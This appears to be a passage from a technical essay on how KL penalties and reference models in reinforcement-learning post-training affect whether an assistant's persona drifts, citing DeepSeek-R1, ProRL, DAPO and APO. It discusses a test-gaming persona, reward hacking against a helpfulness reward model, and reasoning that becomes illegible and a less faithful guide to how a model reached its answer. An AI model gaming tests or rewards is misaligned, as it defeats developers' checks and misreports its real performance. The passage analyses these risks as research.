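If two personas earn the same reward, no number of ideal rounds changes the odds between them. Real training drifts, though, and the penalty's effect on that drift depends on whether the reference stays fixed or is reset. The test-gamer described earlier had 10% of the weight in the best policy under a pass/fail check. Suppose a run drifts by chance to 90% gamer, with every answer passing. Going back to 10% would lower the divergence from the original reference by about 1.8 nats, so the penalty weakly favours going back. If the developer resets the reference at 90%, going back would raise the divergence by about 1.8 nats, so the penalty works against it.

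### Two recipes that replace the reference

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run lasted 10,400 steps with a β of 0.001, and that the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. They did this because a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and they wanted to balance exploration against stability. The first reference was presumably the base model. If training had converged in each of the 26 400-step stretches, the run would have matched one with a fixed reference and a β of about 0.00004, at which 100 nats of divergence from the reference add 0.004 to the penalty.

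The policy changed a great deal. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. It also began mixing English and Chinese within the same chain of reasoning, which DeepSeek suggests happened because the base model's training data were mostly in those two languages. That would fit the third premise, since a penalty toward a base model does little to stop a habit that the base model is already fairly likely to produce. But the base model was the reference for only the first 400 steps, so the run is a weak test of what a fixed base reference permits.

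Every prompt in the run also began by describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons about a user's question before answering. The relevant mixture was therefore the base model's mixture after that description. Pythia's refusals showed how much such a description can shift the mixture.

Starting from a post-trained model did not prevent language mixing either. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to reason in a readable style, and its language became steadily less consistent during training. A separate reward for the share of words in the target language stopped the decline. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek also used it to train DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, while keeping the β of 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps, as before.

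DeepSeek shaped the model's voice through data too. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. For R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational first-person style, because users found that style more engaging. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often. The team warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the team's engineering rather than a humanlike mind.

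To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used reward models of human preference only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. In one test of longer training, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than on a schedule. At each reset, they made a recent copy of the policy the new reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates. Their recipe is a form of prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), in which developers keep training for thousands of steps to see whether reasoning continues to improve. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and used a β of only 0.0001. Over eight successive runs, scores rose by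 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

The researchers reset the reference because, they say, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the useful updates. This is surprising at a β of 0.0001, where 100 nats of exact divergence add only 0.01. The k3 estimator, which they use in the loss, may be responsible. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of one in 20,000 and the reference gives 50%, k3 is about 10,000, and that one token adds about 1 to the penalty. Resetting the reference returns the ratio of the two probabilities to 1.

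It is hard to say how much the resets helped, because the team often changed other things at the same time. For instance, they added instruction-following data in the third run and doubled the number of answers per prompt in the sixth. They also measured the model's skills, not its character. But by design, each reset removed any constraint that the previous reference had placed on the model's manner.

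The same report notes that the case for dropping the penalty often rests on runs that start from base models. When the starting model can already reason coherently, the report argues that the penalty is still worth having because it keeps training stable and the answers varied. This distinction between starting models matters for the argument about personas.

### Training without a reference

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty and briefly explains why. In RLHF, the penalty keeps a model close to where it began while developers adjust its behaviour. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the paper treats the restriction as unnecessary.

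This is a good reason to expect the penalty to hinder learning to reason, but it doesn't show that a model trained without it loses nothing worth keeping. The team started from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had little character to lose. They also rewarded answers using a correctness check, so there was no reward model for unfamiliar text to mislead. Their model scored 50% on the 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base with a β of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. But the team also changed how training clips updates, selects prompts and treats overlong answers, and the paper's breakdown of what each technique added does not include removing the penalty.

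Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, compared runs with and without the KL penalty. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model that answers questions about images, and tested it on two visual math benchmarks.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with a constant penalty weight | 60.5 | 37.5 |
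| GRPO with a weight adapted to difficulty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The MathVista scores appear to be each run's best, so they don't show how performance changed during training. The model trained without the penalty improved faster at first, but its score later fell, while the model trained with a constant penalty improved slowly and kept improving. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks. Hong and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised model forgot some of what it knew as it moved away from the reference.

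Their remedy is to relax the penalty on correct answers to hard questions. If a fraction $d$ of the sampled answers to a question are wrong, they multiply the penalty weight for each correct answer by $1-e^{e(d-1)}$. With eight samples, a correct answer keeps 74% of the normal weight if half the samples are wrong, and 29% if it is the only correct one. This worked well for mathematics, but it could be risky for character, because the penalty is weakest on hard problems, where the test-gamer may be the only persona that passes. General benchmarks might not reveal a change in character.

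Open reports from 2026 suggest that developers are dropping the penalty when they train models for tool use, where a model takes many actions in a row. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, his own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. However, an open training library he cites still uses a constant β of 0.05.

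Some developers omit the reference for practical reasons. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model for Indian entrance examinations on two graphics processors, which did not have enough memory for both a policy and a reference. They trained only 0.15% of the parameters, which also limits change, although Thinking Machines Lab found that a similar restriction did not preserve its model's earlier behaviour. When rewards stopped rising, Rastogi and colleagues also averaged the weights of several earlier checkpoints, which moves a model part of the way back towards its recent state but not towards a chosen character.

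Many of the newer recipes control a different kind of drift. To save time, developers often generate answers with one copy of the model while they update another, and the two copies can assign different probabilities to the same token. Lambert describes methods that ignore any token for which this difference is too large. His team saw more instability in conversations with more than ten assistant turns, and none in those with fewer than five. These methods make each update more reliable, but they always compare the model with a very recent copy. For a persona, they work like a reference that moves almost continuously, and they don't limit the total change.

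Closed laboratories generally do not disclose whether they use a KL penalty or which model serves as its reference. OpenAI and Anthropic described their penalties in 2022, but *DAPO* stated in March 2025 that key details of how OpenAI trained its o1 model were concealed. The trend in open reports may therefore not hold for the most widely used assistants.

### What may hold a persona without a penalty

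The starting model still has a strong influence, because in reinforcement learning the policy learns only from answers it produces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 512 answers per step, about 5.3 million in total. In a run of that size, a persona with a starting weight of 1% would produce about five answers in the first step, enough for the reward to begin reinforcing it. A persona with a weight of one in a million would appear about five times in the entire run if its weight never changed. So when an assistant almost never leaves its character, there are few chances for the reward to reinforce another one.

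This protection has limits. Training can gradually approach a rare character if each of its traits is common enough to appear and earns a little extra reward. When all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO without a penalty makes no update, so nothing reverses earlier drift.

A second source of stability is reinforcement learning itself. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that when many policies would solve a new task, training on a model's own answers tends to find one that is close to the original in KL divergence. Lambert reports its main measurement, that divergence on the new task's data accounted for 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot ($R^2$ = 0.96). In the researchers' tests, training on the model's own answers explained the whole advantage. Pushing down the probability of bad answers, which reinforcement learning does and supervised fine-tuning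 doesn't, made no discernible difference.

A pass/fail check shows why training a model on its own answers might have this effect. If a developer samples answers from a model and trains it on those that pass, the target is the model's original distribution restricted to passing answers. Of all policies that always pass, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers does not specifically target this policy, because the examples could come from any policy that passes.

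The measured divergence was the forward KL, so the usual reverse KL penalty doesn't directly control the quantity that predicted forgetting. The relation between forward KL and forgetting might also weaken once a developer trains against forward KL.

More importantly, a model can forget less and still change character. The comparison was with supervised fine-tuning, which can be very destructive. In another study that Lambert cites, supervised fine-tuning on a navigation task cut accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3% after a change of rules, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The unpenalised model in the *APO* comparison also learned from its own answers, and it still lost general ability. A nearby policy can also have a different persona, since a persona of moderate prior weight is only a few nats away. Far fewer characters are close to an assistant concentrated on one persona than to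 a base model, so the starting model accounts for some of the persona stability that the argument attributes to the reference.

### When no persona fits

All of this assumes that reinforcement learning chooses among characters the model could already imitate. An opposing view holds that this is true only of light training, and that with enough pressure the policy learns whatever strategy earns reward, whether or not any person would think or write that way. On this view, a little reinforcement learning may look like choosing a more careful or deferential character, but a great deal of it produces a policy that the idea of a persona no longer describes.

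Heavy training can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read and a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. This is the main evidence that training does more than move weight from one humanlike character to another, since that alone should leave the reasoning humanlike. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Enforcing a single language slightly lowered coding scores, so the mixing may have been useful.

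The example is not decisive. Bilingual people mix languages too, and people often write "wait" when they notice a mistake. The persona selection model also allows for new skills, and a character that has learned a private shorthand may still be the same character when it talks to a user. It is unclear how much training would make the description in terms of personas fail, or how anyone would recognise that it had failed.

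If the opposing view is right, the choice of reference matters for a different reason. Under a base reference, a humanlike persona can incur a small penalty, while a strategy no writer uses can incur a large one because the base model gives it low probability. Suppose a strange notation adds 0.05 nats per token over a 10,000-token answer. The total is 500 nats, which is a penalty of 0.5 at a β of 0.001. A fixed base reference would apply this penalty throughout the run. With a moving reference, the penalty falls to zero at the next reset, because the new reference already uses the notation. Without a reference, there is no penalty. By moving or dropping the reference, recent recipes have given up the restraint on unusual strategies that a base reference provides best.

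### Several references at once

A developer could also penalise a policy's divergence from several models, and the effect on a persona depends on how the penalties are combined. Suppose three reference models adopt a persona with probabilities of 0.05, 0.0001 and 0.0001. If the developer averages these probabilities, the reference becomes a mixture of the three models. The persona then has a probability of 0.0167, and a policy that always adopts it has a divergence of 4.1 nats. A mixture allows any behaviour that is likely under at least one member. With $K$ equally weighted members, the divergence from the mixture exceeds the divergence from the member closest to the policy by at most ln $K$, or 1.1 nats for three.

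The other obvious option is to subtract a separate reverse KL penalty for each model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that this is equivalent to a single penalty toward a geometric average. If the penalties have weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1, then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_G)-\ln F,\qquad \pi_G=\frac{1}{F}\prod_i \pi_i^{\alpha_i},$$

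where $F$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and is never greater than 1 itself. The term with $F$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Before dividing by $F$, the geometric average gives the persona a probability of 0.0008, or 7.1 nats. This is the average of the three separate divergences, 3.0, 9.2 and 9.2. A geometric average resists whatever any member finds very unlikely, and if one member gives an answer a probability of zero, so does the average.

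The paper also describes other researchers' earlier approximation, which leads to a harmonic average (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals). The table also includes the lowest of the three probabilities, which a pessimistic reference would use.

| How the probabilities combine | Persona's probability, before rescaling | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (mixture) | 0.0167 | 4.1 |
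| Geometric average | 0.0008 | 7.1 |
| Harmonic average | 0.00015 | 8.8 |
| Lowest | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

Rescaling hardly changes the geometric figure if the three models word their other answers in the same way. If they word them differently, no single wording has a high probability under all three, and $F$ becomes small. Suppose this cuts the combined weight of the ordinary answers to a tenth, while the models still word the persona's answers alike. Rescaling then lowers the persona's divergence from 7.1 to 4.8 nats. A geometric average can therefore favour a character with stock phrases common to all the models over a usual voice that each model words differently.

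A penalty toward the geometric average of several assistants also discourages good traits that only one of them has. If one of three assistants readily admits mistakes and the other two almost never do, the penalty discourages admitting mistakes as strongly as it would discourage a vice with the same probabilities.

The two members could be the base model and the assistant. For the persona that post-training cut from a weight of 1% to one in a million, the ceiling was 4.6 nats with the base as the reference and 13.8 with the assistant. An equal mixture of the two models gives a ceiling of 5.3 nats, so adding the base to the reference removes nearly all the protection that the assistant provided. Equal penalties toward both models give 9.2 nats before rescaling, halfway between the two original ceilings. A developer could set the weights on the two penalties to choose how much of the old reward,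 in the sense of the earlier identity, to carry into a new run.

A mixture also arises naturally from forward KL penalties. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that several of them are equivalent to one toward the mixture $\bar\pi$, and that the best policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\bar\pi(y\mid x)}{\tilde Z(x)-r(x,y)},$$

where $\tilde Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the persona in the three-model example scores 0.1 more than everything else and β is 0.01. Under this forward penalty, the persona takes 90% of the best policy and the other characters keep 10%. Under a reverse penalty toward the same mixture, they keep 0.3%. The forward penalty doesn't stop the persona from dominating, but it leaves the alternatives common enough to keep appearing in training, where a later reward could still favour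 them.

These results are proofs about ideal policies, without experiments on trained models. They also assume that a developer can compute the probability of every sampled answer under each reference, but Rastogi and colleagues could not fit even one reference model into memory.
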